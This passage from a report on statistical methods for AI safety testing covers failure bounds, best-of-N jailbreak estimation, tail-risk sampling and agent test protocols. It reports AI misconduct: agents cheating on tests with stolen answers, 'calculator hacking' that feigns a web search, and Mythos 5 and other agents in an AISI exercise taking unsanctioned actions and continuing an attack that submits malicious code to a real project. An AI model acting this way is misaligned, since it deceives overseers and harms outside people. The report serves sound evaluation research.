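The evaluator may face the same bound even without a cache. Suppose the 300 runs are ten fresh runs of each of 30 prompts, and the evaluator wants to know about a wider population of prompts. How much the repeated runs add depends on the intraclass correlation, which the evaluator can't estimate if every result is safe, because the results don't vary. The cautious choice is to assume that repeated runs add nothing, set n to 30 and report a bound of 9.5%. If the evaluator instead drew 300 different prompts at random from that population and ran each once, the bound would be 1%, but it would apply only to the average across prompts, not to any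 single prompt.

If the failure probability were as high as the 1% bound allows, another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The bound covers only failures that the judge detects. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound on the true failure rate doubles to about 2%.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a stricter version of this reasoning to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT replies. They assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. The audit found none, which on those assumptions rules out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurs in more than about one reply in 35,000. If the audit could always detect a new kind from a single appearance, the limit would be about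 a quarter as high. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is thin, because the method was shown to detect only one fairly common behaviour, in retrospect.

### Retries and changes in use

Retries increase the number of people who get a harmful answer, even if the failure rate per request stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people send a prompt that produces a harmful answer 5% of the time. With one attempt each, about 50 of them will get one. If everyone who gets a refusal tries again, up to ten attempts, about 401 will. The 1,000 people will send about 8,000 requests in total, so the rate per request is still 5%. An evaluator who wants to know how many people will get harmful answers therefore has to estimate how often users retry as well as how often the model fails.

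These figures assume independent attempts, but retries may depend on what came before. A user may leave the refusal in the conversation and argue with it, and an attacker may rewrite the prompt after each failure. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the number of attempts until the first unsafe answer, a measure that makes sense even when attempts are not independent.

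Their method trains a model to predict how many attempts each prompt will last before it produces an unsafe answer. It then uses a separate set of prompts to check and adjust the predictions so that, for example, about 90% of prompts last at least as long as predicted. The guarantee holds on average over prompts from the same source, with a margin that shrinks as the number of test prompts grows, but a particular prompt can still fail much sooner. The guarantee also applies only if new users retry the same way the test did, so it wouldn't cover attackers who invent a new strategy.

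A change in what people ask can matter as much as retries. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation tries to avoid this problem by testing new models on recent real conversations. Williams and colleagues compared its forecasts with the rates they measured after release. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

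The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the test software and the live service, not to changes in users' requests. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. So a sample of real prompts is not enough for an accurate forecast if the model's tools behave differently in the test.

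For GPT-5.4, the simulation was also no more accurate overall than a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It did better when rates changed substantially, and was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates moved by at least half. Outside evaluators can use the public WildChat conversations instead of recent private traffic, but the average error is larger, at 2.4-fold compared with 1.75-fold.

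### Predicting more attempts than the test made

An attacker may try a prompt 1,000 times when an evaluator can run it only 100 times. If a prompt fails with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Using each prompt's observed failure rate as p works badly here, because the result is zero for every prompt with no observed failures. A prompt that fails on average once in 500 attempts has an 82% chance of producing no failures in 100 runs, but an 86% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

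Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by estimating how failure probabilities vary across prompts. They assume that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and find the values that best explain the number of failures on each prompt. Let S(n) be the share of prompts that have failed at least once after n attempts. The prediction for a larger number N is

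S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of prompts have failed after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 80% will have failed after 1,000 and 90% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of prompts that have held out. A larger α makes that share fall faster. (The paper's discussion has this the wrong way round at one point, but the formula is clear.)

Feng and colleagues tested the beta method on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests broken after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the observed-rate shortcut. The beta method's largest error, about six points, was for an attack on GPT-4.1 mini that randomly changed letters and capitals. The attack eventually broke 88.6% of requests, while the beta method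 predicted 82.5% and the shortcut 67.0%. The random changes were less effective than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth.

Kazdan and colleagues reached similar conclusions with programming and mathematics problems and harmful requests, using 10,000 attempts per item to check their predictions. Their beta method was the most accurate in nearly all their comparisons. A common alternative fits a straight line to the estimates for different k on a logarithmic scale. It treats those estimates as independent and equally precise, although they all come from the same runs. Some of its predictions exceeded 100%.

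To save money, Kazdan and colleagues give the next run to whichever item has had the fewest successes so far. Choosing runs this way would distort a simple average of observed rates, but the beta method is still valid because it accounts for the number of runs and successes for each item.

Both teams assume that every attempt at an item has the same chance of success, so their methods don't cover attackers who learn from refusals. The fitted curve applies only to the kind of prompts tested. A beta distribution may not describe the extreme tail well, and Kazdan and colleagues could not check probabilities below about one in 10,000.

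### Failures too rare to sample

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that checking one answer per request can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small models. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

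Judge errors could explain part of this increase, because even very rare errors add up over 10,000 answers. But the same judge flagged far fewer requests for Olmo, so errors can explain most of Llama's increase only if they are more common on Llama's refusals than on Olmo's. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* does not establish how many of the extra successes in repeated sampling are real. In its own test of 50 requests, an informal manual review found genuine successes for 42% of them, so at least some of the extra successes are probably real.

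Angell and colleagues avoid most of the sampling with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample from this version and correct for how much more often it produces harmful answers than the original. If the unsafe version produces answer x with probability q(x) and the original produces it with probability p(x), each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The original model's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer is the total of these weights divided by the number of samples.

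Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so once in ten. An evaluator who draws 500 samples from the original model has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. 500 samples from the unsafe version would contain about 50, with an average weight of 0.001, which gives the correct estimate of one in 10,000.

These estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Agreement is harder to judge for very rare failures, because a one-in-10,000 failure appears only about once in 10,000 samples. Some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, too low to check by direct sampling. The method can miss risk if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does. It also requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most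 leading models.

Even an accurate estimate of one prompt's failure probability is a poor guide to close variants. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated failure probability of about one in a million, but its riskiest rewording had a 19% probability of failure. Running the original request 10,000 times would probably have produced no failures.

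In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of prompts to predict the failure probability of the worst prompt in a much larger set. They measure each sampled prompt's failure probability and look at how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the highest failure probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

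Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically fails once in 10⁶ attempts and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will fail once in about 10^2.67, or 460, attempts, and the worst of 100,000 will fail once in about 60. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest values in the sample, so one unusual prompt among those ten can change the forecast considerably.

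They tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. For the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt is sent once, predictions from 1,000 test prompts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

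In most of these tests, "harmful answer" meant one specified sentence, whose probability the researchers could calculate directly. This let them check forecasts for many thousands of prompts, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

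Angell and colleagues' method can supply the missing probabilities of any harmful answer. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. This is probably easier than predicting the worst of many unrelated requests. If they split the rewordings individually, nearly every original request had versions in both groups.

None of these tests comes close to the scale of a popular chatbot. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts at most a thousandfold and did not study changes in the kinds of prompts people send. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10%. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but that would not find failures that arise only when a new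 model has abilities that people have not yet used.

### Choosing the best result

Stored runs are misleading when an evaluator uses the same runs to choose something and then to measure it. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model's instructions, each with a 50% chance of producing safe behaviour on each run. With 100 runs per version, the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 59% on average, an apparent improvement of nine points even though all the versions are equally good. There is a 44% chance that at least one version will score 60% or more.

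The winning version needs fresh runs, which will average 50%. Combining them with the original 100 leaves some of the bias, because the average of 59% and 50% is almost 55%. Running more tests before choosing a version helps more. With 1,000 runs per version, the best score would average about 53%. For the same reason, if a tester picks the most successful of 20 jailbreaks, its recorded success rate will usually be too high.

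Selection can undermine a zero-failure bound too. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of having no failures in 300 runs. If a developer makes 20 small changes that have no effect and repeats the test after each one, there is a 63% chance that at least one test will show no failures. The developer can't report the 1% bound for the version that passed as if it were the only one tested.

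Evaluators can make selection visible by publishing their choices before they see the results. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests in advance. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the figures they were using for comparison. Both corrections made their method look worse, and the p-value for its advantage over a traditional test rose from 0.006 to 0.047. Although this is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, they say the result no longer counts as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the data.

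Fresh runs of the same prompts remove the effect of luck in the earlier runs, but one version may still have won because those prompts happened to suit it. To claim that that version is safer in general, the developer also needs to test on new prompts.

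## How do test protocols handle variation across runs of an agent?

A run is independent evidence only if earlier runs can't affect it. This is easy to arrange when a model answers a single question, but agents work with files, websites and other programs, which may change between runs or keep traces of earlier ones. Test protocols therefore have to control an agent's environment as well as its model.

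### Tools, timing and leftover files

An agent's result can change even if its model makes the same choices. Mustahsan and colleagues list several causes in outside services, including slow responses, unstable results and rate limits (caps on how many requests a service accepts). The testing program's rules for retrying failed calls and stopping slow runs add more variation. Mustahsan and colleagues say most benchmarks do not measure these effects. In their own tests, an agent had 120 seconds per question, so a slow search service could lower its score even if the model worked as well as before.

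Running agents at the same time can make their results depend on one another. If 50 runs use the same service at once and it fails for five minutes, many will time out together, so they provide less evidence than 50 runs spread over several days. Limiting steps instead of seconds prevents a slow server from cutting an agent's work short, although a run that hangs still needs a time limit.

Leftover files are a more serious problem because they let an agent's behaviour in one run affect later runs. Suppose an agent cheats on a test in 10% of runs on a clean machine and saves the stolen answers in a file. Any later agent that can see the file cheats half the time. If the machine isn't cleaned between runs, the rate of cheating over ten runs will average 24% instead of 10%. The chance of seeing no cheating in all ten runs is still 35%, the same as on a clean machine, because the file doesn't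 exist until an agent has cheated.

Restoring the same starting state before every run prevents changes made by one agent from affecting the next run. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in 23 web applications, such as accounting and customer-record systems. The applications run in containers, which are packaged copies of a program and everything it needs. Before each task, the testing program restores the containers to a predefined state, with fixed software versions, settings and data. All runs also have the same limits on time and steps.

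Resetting the environment between runs clears what earlier runs left behind, but the model's own behavior still varies. For four models on SaaS-Bench, taking the best of three attempts at each task raised the average partial-credit score by about 8 points over a single attempt. If scores on a task roughly follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so an 8-point gain implies a standard deviation of nine or ten points between runs of the same task.

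Restoring the same state before each run also limits the results to that state. If the starting data includes an unprotected password, every agent will have the chance to misuse it, and more runs won't average this out. An evaluator needs to test several starting states to make claims about offices in general, just as they need to test several wordings to make claims about differently worded requests.

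A reset can't remove what an agent leaves on someone else's computer. In July 2026, for example, AISI's agents found accounts and instructions online that one agent had advertised in public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Restoring AISI's own machines would not have deleted those messages. Some agents were also running at the same time, so a clean-up between runs would not have isolated them from each other.

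AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has tightened internet access, begun to monitor tests while they run, and reviewed how it designs them. These changes are mainly meant to prevent harm, but tighter internet access also makes it harder for one run to influence another.

### 60,000 runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's score varies when the set-up stays the same. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported fault in a real program and automated tests check the repair. They tested three open-weight models, each at two temperatures, with two scaffolds (the programs that carry out a model's tool calls and return the results), for a total of 12 configurations. Each configuration ran through all 500 tasks ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories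 in total.

The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. This range is hard to compare with those from other studies because it grows with the number of passes. If scores follow a normal distribution, the range is typically about 3.1 standard deviations for ten passes and 1.7 for three. The standard deviation, which doesn't have this problem, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about nine passes per agent to detect a two-point improvement reliably.

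Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores noticeably steadier. This table shows the average share of tasks solved and the standard deviation between passes for five pairs of model and scaffold:

| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
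| Devstral 2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |

Bjarnason and colleagues say that the variation never fell at temperature zero and sometimes rose. The rises could easily be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten passes has a margin of error of about a quarter. But DeepSWE-preview's score clearly dropped, by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. Lowering the temperature to reduce noise would have made the agent much weaker without making the measurement more precise. The scaffold mattered even more for Devstral 2, which solved almost twice as many tasks with nano-agent as with R2E-Gym.

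Runs of the same task began to differ very early. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the first differing token had a median position of 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B matched for 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug in the web framework Django. One run then continued with "Let me search", looked only in a file whose location it had guessed, and put its fix in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole folder, and fixed the bug.

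An early difference in wording doesn't always matter this much, since two runs can phrase their plans differently and reach the same result. The five-run flip rate, the share of tasks an agent solves in some but not all of five runs, gives a sense of how often it might. As mentioned earlier, DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym at temperature 1 had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In a typical group of five runs, it therefore solved 15.5% of tasks every time, never solved 47.1%, and had mixed results on the other 37.4%, which is its flip rate. Devstral 2 on nano-agent had a flip rate of 27.1%. Most of these changes cancel out in the overall score, which is why it varies by only a point or two.

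The study doesn't show how much of the variation comes from tools and how much from the server that runs the model. It also measured coding ability, so its flip rates may not apply to safety tests. Both scaffolds kept the whole message history, whereas many agents on long tasks use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary when it becomes too long. The model usually writes the summary, so compaction can also make two runs diverge.

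### Replaying recorded tool results

Long runs are expensive, so evaluators sometimes reuse part of an earlier run. The cheapest way is to replay its recorded tool results in a new run, but these results are valid only while the agent takes the same actions as in the earlier run.

Suppose a log shows that an agent listed the files in a folder and then opened one called "notes". If a new agent also lists the files, the recorded list is correct. If it then deletes "notes" instead, the log has no result for that action. If it lists the folder again, the recorded list is wrong because it still includes the deleted file. A store of tool results therefore needs a key that covers the current command and every earlier action that could have changed the environment.

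New runs soon diverge from the recorded run. If an agent repeats each recorded action 90% of the time, only 12% of runs will still match the log after 20 steps. In the Django example, the first tool call differed from the log.

Discarding the runs that diverge from the recorded run would bias the result towards what happened in that run. Suppose the recorded run ended in harm, 12% of new runs follow it to the end, and 5% of the others would cause harm in another way. The true rate of harm is about 16%, but among the runs that match the recording it is 100%. When an agent takes an action that isn't in the recording, the evaluator has to carry it out in a restored copy of the environment or have another model simulate the result. A restored copy gives real results but requires saving the state of the files, databases and running programs as well as the messages. A simulation is easier to set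 up and safer for dangerous actions, but it may contain mistakes that the agent notices.

### Continuing from a saved midpoint

Evaluators can also save a run partway through and let the agent continue from there many times. As with Anthropic's replays, the result is not the rate for whole runs. If M is the event that a run reaches the saved point, the chance of harm in a whole run is

P(harm) = P(M) × P(harm | M) + P(not M) × P(harm | not M)

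Continuations estimate only P(harm | M), the probability of harm once a run has reached the point where the continuation starts. In the replays that Kumari describes, this was 83% for Mythos 5. If only 2% of runs reach such a point, attacks by this route occur in about 1.7% of full runs.

Saving several midpoints makes the results more general, but running many continuations from each can make the evidence look stronger than it is. With 20 saved midpoints and 50 continuations from each, an evaluator has 1,000 endings but only 20 independent midpoints. Suppose each midpoint's chance of a safe ending is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, as in the earlier example with prompts. The standard error of the average is then 6.6 percentage points, but the evaluator would calculate 1.6 by wrongly treating all 1,000 endings as independent. Even unlimited continuations would reduce the error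 only to 6.5 points, while 80 midpoints with one continuation each would reduce it to 5.6 points with less than a tenth as many endings.

The 20 starts also have to come from 20 separate runs, because midpoints from the same run share a history. If the evaluator saves every run at step 30, the average estimates the rate for whole runs, provided that harm before step 30 also counts, but if only runs that looked suspicious are saved, the average applies only to those runs.

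### AISI's replay of the July incident

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI announced a replay of the most serious run. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues describe the design in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). They started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to a real software project, and used compaction to summarise everything the agent had done. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, all suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

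The researchers ran 25 continuations with each of nine amounts of added information, from none to all 16 pieces in steps of two, for a total of 225 per model and 2,250 across the ten models in this part of the analysis. Each continuation was limited to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the tool results, using information from the original run. The researchers measured whether the agent continued the attack, which included preparing or attempting it as well as completing it. An agent that only left its earlier malicious work in place did not count.

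This design is well suited to measuring how the added information affects the model's behaviour, because every continuation has the same history and task. However, with 25 continuations, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so small differences between two amounts of information could easily be due to chance. At the intermediate amounts, the researchers also chose at random which pieces to include, so two continuations with eight pieces may differ because of the pieces chosen or because of the model's sampling.

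Rates near 0% or 100% are more precise. With all 16 pieces, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, which gives a 95% lower limit of about 89%. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%).

These limits apply only to continuations from this one summary. They don't estimate how often a new run of the exercise would end in an attack, or even how often the original run would have from the same point. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, and the researchers replaced them with more neutral and accurate wording in all their experiments. The other models also continued from Mythos 5's history, which they might never have produced themselves, so their results show how they respond to another model's half-finished attack.

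AISI's rate for Mythos 5, 25 attacks in 25 runs, can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 83%. If the true rate in AISI's set-up were 83%, that result would occur only about 1% of the time, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is probably due to the test designs, because Anthropic counted replays in which the model began the attack, whereas AISI started its runs when the model was about to submit the code.

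The overall attack rate across the 2,250 continuations is 42%, but this number means little on its own because it depends on which models the researchers chose and on their decision to weight each amount of information equally. Running more continuations from the same point would not make it predict the attack rate in other situations any better.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore ran a broader test with 100 simulated hacking challenges and eight models. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the results still describe agents already in difficulty, but from 100 different starting points. They ran each challenge five times with four of the models, three times with three others and twice with Claude Opus 4.8. They measured the share of runs that reached each of five stages, from investigating an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

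Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60% of its 500 runs. The standard error for new challenges of the same kind is 2.2 points if all challenges are equally likely to lead to an attack, and 4.9 points if each one always gives the same result. The differences between challenges would show where the standard error falls between those two values.

The environment is another source of error. Claude Opus 5 wrote the simulated tool results and labelled the outcomes, and it was also one of the models tested. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of attack, more runs will repeat the mistake.

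### Runs that don't finish

Evaluators have to decide what to do with runs that time out, crash or reach a limit. Mustahsan and colleagues count them as wrong answers, which is cautious when measuring ability. In a safety test, counting an unfinished run as safe can overstate the agent's safety, because the agent may have stopped just before doing something harmful.

In the broader AISI test, Opus 4.8 reasoned at much greater length than the other models and reached its limit of one million tokens in 153 of 200 runs, before using up its turns. It tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs, or about 16. That rate is correct if none of the interrupted runs would have gone on to do so, but it could be as high as about 85% if all of them would have. The true rate is probably far below 85%, but it can't be determined from this test. Järviniemi and colleagues disclose the interruptions and say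 that longer tests could have produced higher rates. Opus 5 reached the limit in only six of 500 runs, so its rate of 1% could have risen to only about 2%.

An evaluator can reasonably replace an unfinished run if the cause had nothing to do with the agent, such as a power failure before its first action, but not if the agent crashed its own machine while attempting an attack, because the agent might behave harmlessly in the replacement run. The evaluator should set the rule for replacing runs before seeing the results and keep the records of any run that is replaced.

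Live monitoring creates another kind of unfinished run. AISI says its new monitoring will be able to block actions outside the scope of a test as they happen. Blocking an attack prevents harm, but the agent still attempted it, so the report should not count the run as safe. AISI also stopped all the related runs when it discovered the July incident. A run in which the agent had done nothing wrong by then is weaker evidence of safety than one that had finished.

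Evaluators sometimes exclude a whole model. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replay because it was too aware that its surroundings were simulated. In 89% of runs in the broader test, its output stated that its tool results were fabricated. They explain the exclusion and include the model's replay results in an appendix, so readers can judge the effect of the exclusion.

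Choosing only some scenarios has a similar effect. Some results in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) come from the ten scenarios in which the model had misbehaved most often in early testing. The researchers disclose this selection, which is a sensible way to collect examples of the model's reasoning. But a failure rate from those ten scenarios would overstate the rate for the full set, even with fresh runs.

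### Average, any failure or worst run

Protocols also differ in how they combine the runs of one task:

| Test | Runs | Where runs begin | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July exercise | 122 in total, with seven models | Start of the task, with internet access | Number of runs with any unsanctioned action |
| Järviniemi and colleagues' replay | 225 per model | One edited summary of an earlier run | Share of runs that continued the attack |
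| Järviniemi and colleagues' broader test | 2 to 5 for each of 100 challenges | Summary of failed attempts | Share of runs that reached each stage |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 10 for each of 500 tasks | Start of the task | Average, range, pass@5 and pass^5 |
| Shi and colleagues | Up to 3 for each of 106 tasks | Restored containers | Average and best of up to three |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | Usually 64 per question | Start of the question | Average and intraclass correlation |

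As with prompts, the average failure rate doesn't determine how many tasks fail at least once, so a report that gives only one of these figures omits information some readers need.

Like flip rates, counts of tasks with any failure are comparable only when the number of runs is the same. In AISI's broader test, Opus 4.8 attempted each challenge twice and Mythos 5 attempted each five times, so Mythos 5 had more chances to fail. The evaluator could use the formula for groups of runs to estimate each model's chance of failing at least once in two attempts. The failure rate also depends on whether it is calculated per run or per challenge. Claude Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in one run out of 300, which is 0.3% of runs but 1% of challenges.

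The worst run helps show what an agent can do, and AISI examined the most serious July run closely for this reason. It's a poor basis for comparing models, because the worst of 43 runs will usually be worse than the worst of five even if the models are identical. The number of harmful actions can also mislead. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, but says these were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. Runs that used what another agent had left behind belong in the same cluster as that agent's run.

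Official guidance and company reports help with the average. For example, NIST distinguishes a fixed benchmark from a wider population, and OpenAI warns about narrow intervals in its GPT-5 system card. Neither helps with the other choices or makes up for a protocol that doesn't explain how it handles resets or unfinished runs.

### What a report should record

A score is hard to interpret without the transcript of the run. AISI's *Transect* (2026), which introduces a tool for reviewing transcripts, notes that a final score reveals little about which approaches an agent tried, where it got stuck or how the test set-up affected its work. The tool can use a model to label parts of a transcript. Those labels may be wrong, so reviewers need to see the passages they are based on and how the analysis was produced.

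For a hypothetical test of an agent on 100 tasks, a useful record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Dated version, provider, and dates of the first and last runs |
| Sampling settings | Temperature not adjustable, reasoning effort "high", no seed available |
| Agent software | Scaffold version, instructions, tools, and rule for compaction |
| Cache policy | Response cache off; prefix cache on, with its state not controlled |
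| Environment | Container version, restored before every run; no internet access or shared accounts |
| Starting point | Beginning of each task |
| Independent runs | Five fresh runs of each task, 500 in total |
| Limits | 200 steps and two hours per run |
| Unfinished runs | 14 reached the step limit and four had server errors; none replaced |
| Exclusions | No tasks, models or completed runs left out |
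| Judge | Dated version, full instructions, and three verdicts per run |
| Result | 30 unsafe runs (6.0%), spread over 17 tasks; 9.6% if all unfinished runs were unsafe |
| Error estimate | Standard error calculated from the 100 task averages |
| Saved evidence | All transcripts and verdicts, including those of unfinished runs |

If the evaluator had instead continued each of 20 saved runs 25 times, there would still be 500 results. The evaluator would then have to write "20 starts, with 25 continuations of each" in the entry for independent runs, and explain in the report how they chose the 20.
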